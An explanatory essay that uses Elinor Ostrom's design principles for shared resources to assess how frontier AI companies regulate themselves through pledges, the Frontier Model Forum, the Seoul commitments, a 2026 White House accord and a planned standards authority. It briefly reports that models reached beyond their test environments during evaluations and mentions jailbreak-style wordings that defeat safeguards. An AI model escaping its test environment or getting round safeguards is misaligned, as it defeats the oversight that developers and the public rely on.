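# Ostrom's design principles and the self-regulation of frontier AI companies

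## Ostrom's account of how groups govern shared resources

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal maintain it. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this work. Its best-known result is a list of eight design principles, which are features she found in long-lived institutions for governing such resources. The principles can also be used to assess very different arrangements, such as self-regulation by the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Self-regulation means that companies set, apply and enforce rules among themselves, alone or through a joint body. AI companies have been trying it since 2023, with an industry forum, public commitments and a plan for their own standards authority. How useful the principles are for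 understanding these efforts depends on where Ostrom got them and why they work.

### The tragedy of the commons and its two remedies

In his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science*, the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage from the extra grazing with all the other herders. So each herder keeps adding cows until the grass runs out.

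Later writers turned the story into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. If each grazes half of what the meadow can carry, each earns 10 units of profit. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. If both overgraze, both earn nothing. Each herder earns one unit more by overgrazing in either case (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so two sensible herders will both overgraze and earn nothing.

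Over the next two decades, most policy writers thought there was only one solution, but they disagreed about what it was. Hardin and others wanted a state strong enough to force the herders to limit their grazing. Another camp held that only private property would work, with the meadow split into plots. Ostrom pointed out that the two solutions could not both be the only one, and that both camps assumed the solution had to come from outside the group.

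Each remedy also has its own problems. Suppose a government agency fines overgrazers 2 units. If the agency never errs, restraint becomes the better choice. But an agency that judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time will also fine three in ten herders who show restraint. Against a neighbour who shows restraint, a herder then earns 9.4 on average by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both herders therefore overgraze again and each loses 1.4 on average, which is worse than having no agency. In this example the agency must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for its fines to make restraint the better choice. Private plots work badly where rain falls on one half of the meadow one year and the other half the next, and they cannot be used for fish, which move freely through the water.

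Ostrom added an option that both camps had left out, in which the herders negotiate their own contract and split the cost of an enforcer. Either herder can refuse bad terms, so neither has to end up worse off than on the ungoverned pasture, and both gain as long as each one's share of the cost stays below 10. Ostrom acknowledged that this arrangement can fail, because herders can misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support and their monitoring can break down.

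Another objection to Hardin, restated in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), is that he modelled open access, where anyone may enter and no rule limits use, while most real commons belong to a bounded community with rules. According to *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity* (Netting, 1993), European grazing commons were never open access and lasted for centuries without apparent damage.

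### Four types of good

Whether a group faces Hardin's problem depends on the kind of good its members share. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private and public ones. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and in 1977 Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent Ostrom sorted goods into four types by two properties, both matters of degree. Exclusion is the ability to keep people from using a good. Rivalry, which the Ostroms called subtractability, is the extent to which one person's use leaves less for others.

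| | High rivalry | Low rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion is hard** | Common-pool resource: fishery, forest, groundwater basin | Public good: national defence, weather forecast |
| **Exclusion is easy** | Private good: food, clothing, cars | Toll or club good: theatre, private club |

A common-pool resource is thus one from which it is difficult to exclude users and of which one user's share leaves less for others. It resembles both of its neighbours in the table. As with a private good, a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to others. The upkeep of the resource, however, resembles a public good, because a cleaned canal helps every farmer along it, including those who did not help clean it. This invites free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Users of a common-pool resource are therefore tempted both to take too much and to contribute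 too little. With a pure public good, such as a weather forecast, only the second temptation remains, because one person's use leaves no less for others.

Self-government adds another difficulty. Rules benefit everyone who shares the resource, so each user would prefer that someone else write them, watch for cheats and confront offenders. Theorists called this a second-order dilemma, and many concluded that users would never police one another. Ostrom studied real groups to find out whether they did.

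### The comparison and the eight principles

Most of Ostrom's evidence came from fieldwork that anthropologists, historians, rural sociologists and engineers had written up over decades, usually without reading one another's work. Her colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography that approached 5,000 items, and the team selected studies with enough detail on the resource, its users, their rules and the results. Ostrom then compared institutions that had lasted with others that had failed or looked fragile. The lasting ones included mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. The failures included fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka and a groundwater district in the Mojave desert.

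Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that marked out the successes, and gave up. The rules differed too much: Japanese villages gave rights to households, while in eastern Spain the right to water went with a plot of land. The regularities lay one level higher, in features that very different sets of rules had in common. In plain terms, the eight are these:

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
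2. **Rules that fit.** Limits on use suit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in fair proportion to what they get.
3. **A say for those bound.** Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of a breach.
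6. **Cheap dispute settlement.** Users and officials can resolve conflicts quickly, locally and at low cost.
7. **Freedom to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested layers.** Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise its governance in several connected layers.

When Ostrom scored the cases against this list, every institution she rated robust showed all the principles that applied to it, and no failed one clearly showed more than three. The result for the robust institutions is weak evidence, because Ostrom had drawn the list from most of those cases. Three groundwater basins around Los Angeles are a better test. They met only two of the principles while their users were pumping enough water to ruin them, and all eight after the users negotiated new institutions. Those institutions had lasted 30 to 40 years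 when Ostrom wrote.

This is a small sample, and Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and would not claim that any principle was strictly necessary. Other researchers have since tested the list on many more cases. Ostrom did not intend the principles as rules that groups must follow. The farmers and fishers had no such list in mind when they built their institutions, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a less confusing name.

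The largest of Ostrom's cases involved about 15,000 users, and each case lay within a single country. The users depended heavily on the resource for their living. Ostrom studied only users who could not influence market prices and whose actions had little effect on people outside the group sharing the resource. In the lasting cases, families had lived side by side for generations and expected their grandchildren to do the same, which gave them reason to care about the distant future and their reputations.

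### Törbel

Ostrom relied on the anthropologist Robert Netting's study of Törbel, a village of about 600 people on a steep mountainside in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families own their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows privately, while the high summer pastures, forests and wasteland belong to the community. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles forming an association to regulate the communal land.

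Those articles defined who belonged to the group. Buying land in Törbel gave an outsider no right to the common pasture, and the existing rights holders kept the power to decide whom to admit. An inventory from 1507 records the borders of the common land.

The best-known rule, which dates from 1517, is that no citizen may send more cows up to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes largely from a household's own meadows, so neighbours can see roughly what each household's limit is, and nobody can easily inflate it. The rule prevents a villager from buying a herd in spring, fattening it on common grass and selling it in autumn. Owners also usually owe labour or fees in proportion to the cattle they send. The labour includes mending paths and rebuilding corrals that avalanches have damaged. These rules satisfy both parts of the second principle, which are that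 limits on use suit local conditions and that each user's burden is in proportion to the benefit.

All citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect officials. Monitoring takes almost no extra work, because the cows have to be counted as soon as they go up to the herdsmen anyway. Each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A local official fines anyone who sends more cows than allowed and keeps half the money, which gives him a reason to check.

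Ostrom also credits Törbel with graduated sanctions and dispute settlement, though she gives less evidence for these. She mentions substantial fines for sending too many cows, but not fines that rise for repeat offences, and she describes no village court. She does describe a way of preventing quarrels over timber. The forester marks the trees to fell, teams from the eligible households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery assigns the stacks. Nobody gains by building a poor stack, because he may end up with it himself. The village, the canton and the federal state all recognise the users' freedom to organise by treating their association as legitimate. Ostrom marked the eighth principle as not relevant to a resource of this size.

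The pastures have stayed productive for centuries. The rules are only part of the reason, because late marriage, high rates of celibacy and emigration also limited the number of people living off the land until the population grew in the nineteenth century. The villagers were familiar with private property, which they used for their fields, but they kept the pasture in common.

### Why people keep the rules

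It is easier to agree to a limit on water use than to keep to it in a dry year, when a night's stolen water might save the whole crop. These communities had no outside police force to make users comply. Reputation mattered a great deal, but Ostrom doubted that reputation and shared norms were enough, because if they had been, the users would not have gone to the expense of guards and fines.

Researchers now call her explanation conditional cooperation. Most people will follow a burdensome rule if they believe that it achieves something and that most others are following it, but not if they would be the only ones doing so. Ostrom sums up this commitment as "I will if you will". She borrows from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who described taxpayers' behaviour as quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay, but partly because they know that the state will pursue those who don't.

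A promise of this kind depends on information from monitoring. A farmer who walks the canal and finds no cheating learns that it is safe to keep obeying the rules. This private benefit helps solve the second-order dilemma because it rewards the person who monitors. Well-made rules also make monitoring easier. Where farmers take turns using the water, the next in line is already there, waiting for the current user to finish. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers rotate daily among named fishing spots, and anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the boat whose turn it is.

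On this account, small penalties make sense even when a fine is far below what the offender stood to gain, as it was in the Spanish irrigation systems. An offender who gets caught learns that others would get caught too, which is a reason to trust them to comply. A heavy fine on a neighbour in a bad year might only cause resentment. Penalties have to rise for repeat offenders because their example can lead others to stop complying, and each new breach makes the next more likely.

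Real groups tolerated some rule-breaking, whereas many game-theory models of the time assumed that a single breach would end cooperation for good. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was cutting forbidden wood from the commons at night, and nearly everyone knew it. The inspectors kept quiet because they judged that the hardship would pass and that the forest could withstand the cutting. The thieves took only what they needed. Another village could not be so lenient during a drought, because one broken dike could ruin the neighbours. All the grown men patrolled together every night until the drought ended.

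The remaining principles protect the same expectation in other ways. Without boundaries, strangers can harvest what members have saved. Users are more likely to think rules are worth keeping if the rules fit local conditions and the users can amend them. Disputes need an inexpensive forum because people can disagree about even a simple duty. If each household owes one worker for canal-cleaning day, for example, they may disagree about whether a nine-year-old counts. If nobody settles that, households will soon send only children and the very old. Valencia's farmers have taken such disputes to a weekly water court for centuries.

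Governments can undo a group's self-governance by refusing to recognise it. When Nepal nationalised its village forests to protect them, villagers who had long looked after the trees concluded that they had lost control of them and began overcutting on a large scale. The government reversed the policy in 1978 and began handing forests back.

Nested layers let a group start small, where people can see what their neighbours do, and build upwards. Ostrom admitted that her account explains how groups sustain rules better than how they come to make them, but the Los Angeles basins show one way this can happen. The water companies and cities there began with a voluntary association that mainly gathered and shared facts about the groundwater. Once that was in place, they negotiated limits on pumping, had a court make them binding and set up public districts to manage the basins.

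## The agreements and bodies through which AI companies regulate themselves

The water users of Los Angeles formed an association before they agreed on limits. Frontier AI companies first made promises to the US government, then announced an association five days later. They have made more promises since, and three of them are now planning an authority that would set standards for the industry.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

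On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months earlier, and Congress had passed no law on advanced AI models. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

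The most relevant of the eight commitments here was to red-team models, which means having people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities. The tests were to cover misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, such as biological and cyber attacks. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which announced the deal, independent experts would carry out part of the testing before release.

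The companies also promised to tell one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what each new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

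The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the commitments that mention particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Its examples of models that a new one had to surpass include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The promise to test therefore did not cover the products that the companies were already selling. The document also set no fixed measure of power, such as a test score or an amount of computing.

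The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody received a budget or staff to check whether the companies kept them, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. The commitment to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards did lead to something more permanent.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. They defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that are more capable than the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone releases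 a better model, as it does in the White House text.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance science and independent research, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. None of these includes inspecting or penalising members. The founders announced plans for a charter, an executive board to lead the work and an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. In October 2023 they appointed the first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum relies on its member companies for much of its technical expertise.

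On the same day as Meserole's appointment, the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund was mainly meant to pay for better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) puts the leading technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes the fund tiny by comparison.

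Much of the Forum's public output consists of technical reports. One covers frontier capability assessments, which test whether a model could increase risks to public safety. A model might, for example, help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out advanced cyber attacks or act on its own in dangerous ways. The report describes emerging industry practice, and the Forum calls it a snapshot because the science is changing so fast. Companies can learn from it how others run these assessments, but it doesn't require them to run any.

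The information-sharing agreement goes further. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed it. It covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to attack or misuse models, and concerning new capabilities. Sharing flaws helps because a way of wording requests that defeats one model's safeguards often works on rival models too, so a company that finds one can warn the others before somebody uses it against them.

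Competitors also have reasons to keep quiet, since a flaw is embarrassing and news of a new capability may help a rival. The agreement gives them a channel and terms for sharing such information, much as banks and power companies already exchange warnings about cyber attacks. The members do not publish what they exchange because a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share, or how quickly.

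### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was much more international than the one at the White House. Besides the large American developers, it included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later, which brought the total to 20.

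The main duty was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The signatories agreed on what such a policy should contain:

- how the company will assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before training and before release
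- thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it
- the measures that the company will take to keep risks below those thresholds
- what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold anyway

The last point included the strongest promise in any of these agreements, which was that a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

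Other commitments concerned accountability. Companies would assign responsibility for the framework within their organisations and provide the resources to carry it out. They would also report publicly on how they were applying it and explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, played. They could withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

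The companies came up with the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. At the summit, the other signatories promised to do the same.

One threshold in Anthropic's framework was a model's ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific education in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. So in May 2025 it released the model with stricter protection against theft of the weights and with filters aimed at questions about such weapons. Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, decided whether the model might have crossed it, and chose the response.

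The Seoul commitments call for companies to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but leave the final choice to each signatory. Two companies can therefore both keep the commitments while tolerating quite different levels of danger. The two host governments published the commitments but created no permanent office to judge the companies' frameworks.

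### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments during evaluations. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new agreement at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the earlier agreements in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign this one.

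The agreement's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

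Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. This applies during both training and deployment and covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
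2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

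Large companies have long handled their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with standards written by someone outside the company, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent yet. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, as the safety frameworks promised at Seoul were supposed to do.

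The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models improve, which could fill part of this gap. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Outside testing, for example, was part of the 2023 commitments, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that the accord was "a start" and that the companies would do more.

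Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it created no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By early December a White House task force on AI, chaired by Jay Clayton, had agreed deadlines with the companies for all four layers, the last of them on 31 January 2027. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences for a company that misses a deadline are unknown.

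### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While the White House was collecting signatures, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a more ambitious plan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms.

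That month the companies and the administration seemed close to agreeing on such a body, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes. The companies wanted it to have federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

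Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in Chinese, gives the fullest public description of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support third-party testing before a company deploys a model, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify the organisations and individuals who audit AI companies. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. These measures could supply some of what the White House accord lacks, since auditors would need qualifications and would have a common standard to apply.

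The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. They favoured adding further tests to CAISI's. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work was still undecided.

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would develop the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners did not expect Meta or most developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to join the first round, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would have little say in writing them. Cohere's chief executive had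 already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times.

The group considered people with experience in both parties' administrations for its leadership. Those discussed for posts such as chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. Li writes that the list was preliminary and that the group had not yet approached some of these people.

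The biggest gap in the plan was enforcement. In late September the companies had not yet said what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored its standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Pledges, forums and regulators

It is useful to distinguish pledges, forums and regulators, because press coverage and politicians often describe them as if they were all the same kind of thing. A 2023 *Infosecurity Magazine* headline announcing the Frontier Model Forum called it a body to regulate AI, but the Forum has no power to regulate. Trump praised the "self-policing" of companies that had just signed an accord with no means of enforcement.

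A pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct. The 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the White House accord are all pledges, although the accord is unusual because each signatory also promises to appoint people to check on it. A more typical example is the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed in early December 2026. The ten principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted them. Signatories undertake to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

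A forum is a standing organisation in which companies meet, pool knowledge and work out common practices. The Frontier Model Forum has staff and money but no authority over its members. It can use the information-sharing agreement to tell them things they would not otherwise know.

A regulator can require companies to follow a rule, find out whether they do and penalise those that don't. It doesn't have to be part of the state. In Törbel, for example, the villagers' own official fined anyone who sent too many cows to the summer pasture. SAFA would be a regulator in this sense only if its founders gave it the power to demand tests or information from companies and to act on the results.

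Suppose a company promises an outside audit and then quietly skips it. With only a pledge, the other signatories may never find out, and if they do, they can only complain or stop keeping the promise themselves. In a forum, they have regular chances to ask about the missing audit, but the company can decline to answer. A regulator can order the audit and penalize the company if it refuses.

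## What frontier AI companies share

Ostrom found her principles among people who shared a visible resource, such as a canal or a pasture. Frontier AI companies compete for customers, and most keep their best models and training data to themselves. Each company's actions still affect the others through three less visible things that none of them owns: knowledge about how to make AI safe, the industry's reputation and the world's limited margin for accidents. Only the margin for accidents closely resembles a pasture, though not perfectly.

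### Safety knowledge

Suppose a company publishes a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users. Every rival can then use the method, and their use takes nothing away from the company that discovered it. Published safety knowledge is therefore a public good, and nobody can overuse it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies and countries may free-ride and produce too little of it.

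The shortfall is probably worst in exploratory research, which costs a lot at the start and produces ideas that spread easily. Public grants are the usual remedy, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests an alternative in which the law makes AI companies insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The companies would then in effect all be paying into a joint programme of safety research.

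Companies also have reasons of their own to pay for this work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, points out that the temptation to free-ride on data that makes models safer depends on how customers respond to safety. Some findings also give a company so little advantage that it loses almost nothing by sharing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, compares sharing such findings to the cooperation between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards.

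Sharing a finding is harder when it makes a model both safer and more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement, and it gives companies a reason to keep some safety knowledge secret. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, which are a club good because outsiders don't receive them.

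### The industry's reputation

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) explain that this commons exists only when outsiders can't judge each firm separately, so one firm's failure lowers the standing of all. News of contaminated spinach, for example, hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with no contamination. They also cite older research on share prices, which found that a recall by one drug company cut the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 per cent, and that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more value than those of the company issuing the recall.

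Firms can also suffer together because a government treats them all alike. It may do so because a single rule is easier to administer, or because officials can't tell careful firms from careless ones. The US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which producers had contributed to them. The White House accord likewise sets the same four layers of controls for every signatory, whether or not that company's models had ever reached beyond a test environment.

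Reputation is hard to place among the four types of good. It is difficult to exclude a careless company from the benefits of the industry's good name. Unlike a fish stock, that good name does not shrink with use, but a scandal damages it for everyone at once. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argue that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, which means that the worst contributor determines how much of it there is. If they are right, extra care by the best AI companies does little for the industry's name while one careless rival remains.

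Companies can protect their reputation without making their products safer. Barnett and King point out that an industry body can ward off penalties through joint lobbying or publicity even if its members perform no better than before.

### The margin for accidents

Hardin (1968) noted in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that people can ruin a commons by putting something harmful into it as well as by taking something out. Each factory owner finds it cheaper to discharge waste than to clean it, because everyone downstream shares the damage. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) therefore lists the atmosphere, into which everyone releases greenhouse gases, alongside fisheries and forests.

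The world's capacity to absorb AI accidents may be a common-pool resource, because without a law nobody can stop a developer from using it up, and what one release uses is not available for the next. For example, if hackers use a new model to find hundreds of software flaws, security teams need time to repair them. A second reckless release in the same month would come while those teams were already overstretched.

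The classification is less clear if the danger is a small chance of one great disaster. Suppose each careless release carries an independent 1 per cent chance of causing it. Five such releases carry a combined chance of 4.9 per cent, but the fifth is no more dangerous than the first. Earlier releases leave less room for later ones only if there is a limit on the total risk. If people would accept at most a 5 per cent chance over a decade, five releases in that time would use up nearly all of it and a sixth would exceed it. Nobody has set such a limit or measured how much spare capacity security teams and other defenders have.

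| | Exclusion | Rivalry | Type of good | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety knowledge** | Hard once published | Low | Public good; club good if only members receive it | Companies produce too little |
| **Industry reputation** | Hard | Low in ordinary use, but a scandal harms all | Weak-link public good with some features of a commons | One company damages it |
| **Margin for accidents** | Hard without a law | High if the total has a limit | Common-pool resource | Companies use it up |

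### Five companies and a safety test

An example with invented numbers shows when companies have a reason to restrain one another. Five companies each have a model that is almost ready. Any of them can skip a safety test and gain 10 by reaching the market sooner. Each skipped test makes all five companies, including the one that skipped it, lose 4 through reduced public trust and stricter regulation.

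A company that skips the test gains 10 and loses 4, so it is better off by 6 whatever the others do. But if all five skip, each gains 10 and loses 20, ending at −10 instead of the 0 it would have had if all five had run the test. In general, if a company gains *b* by skipping and each of the *n* companies loses *c* as a result, there is a dilemma whenever *b* is more than *c* but less than *n* times *c*. In this example, *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *n* times *c* is 20.

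An agreement can be worthwhile even if some companies stay out. If three companies test and two skip, the three end at −8 each, which is still better than the −10 they would get without an agreement. The two that skip do best, with 2 each. If only two companies test, they end at −12 each, which is worse than having no agreement. So a body like SAFA, whose planners expect it to start without every developer, can still benefit its members. But each member could gain 6 by secretly skipping its own test, so members need a way to check on one another.

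The result also depends on who bears the harm. In each row of this table, one skipped test does harm of 20 in total.

| Who bears the harm from one skipped test | Skipper's net gain | Each company's result if all five skip |
|---|---|---|
| Each company bears 4 | 6 | −10 |
| The skipper bears 12 and each other company 2 | −2 | −10 |
| Each company bears 1 and outsiders bear 15 | 9 | 5 |

When a company that skips the test bears a harm of 12 itself, each company runs the test out of self-interest. Liability law could shift the harm onto the company that skips. Insurers could do so by charging careless companies more, and the public could do so if it can tell the companies apart. The companies would then not need an agreement about testing.

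When outsiders bear most of the harm, the companies are better off if they all skip the test. Together they gain 25, while outsiders lose 75. Self-regulation then has no dilemma to solve, and a body that served its members perfectly would drop the test. Ostrom's cases are of little help here because she chose groups whose actions had little effect on outsiders.

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) says that users change their rules only if they expect to gain more than it costs to agree on the new rules, adjust to them and monitor them. Moving from no tests to universal testing is worth 10 units to each company if the companies bear all the harm equally. If outsiders bear 15 of every 20 units of harm, the same move leaves each company 5 units worse off, even before counting monitoring.

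No one knows what share of the harm would fall on the companies. A disaster could be so large that even a small share would make them want restraint. If a skipped test did harm of 1,000 and only 2 per cent fell on the five companies, they would bear 20 between them, as in the original example. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it does to others.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public raised the same issue in October 2026. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing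 contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission is unsurprising, since a share prospectus exists to warn investors, but it means that Anthropic's main public account of its risks concentrates on harm to its owners.

### Four premises

The case for applying Ostrom's principles to frontier AI companies is an argument from analogy. It has four premises:

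1. The companies share a resource.
2. Careless development and release use it up.
3. The companies depend on it.
4. They can see it shrink in time to act.

If all four are true, the features that kept pastures and canals going for centuries may help AI companies too.

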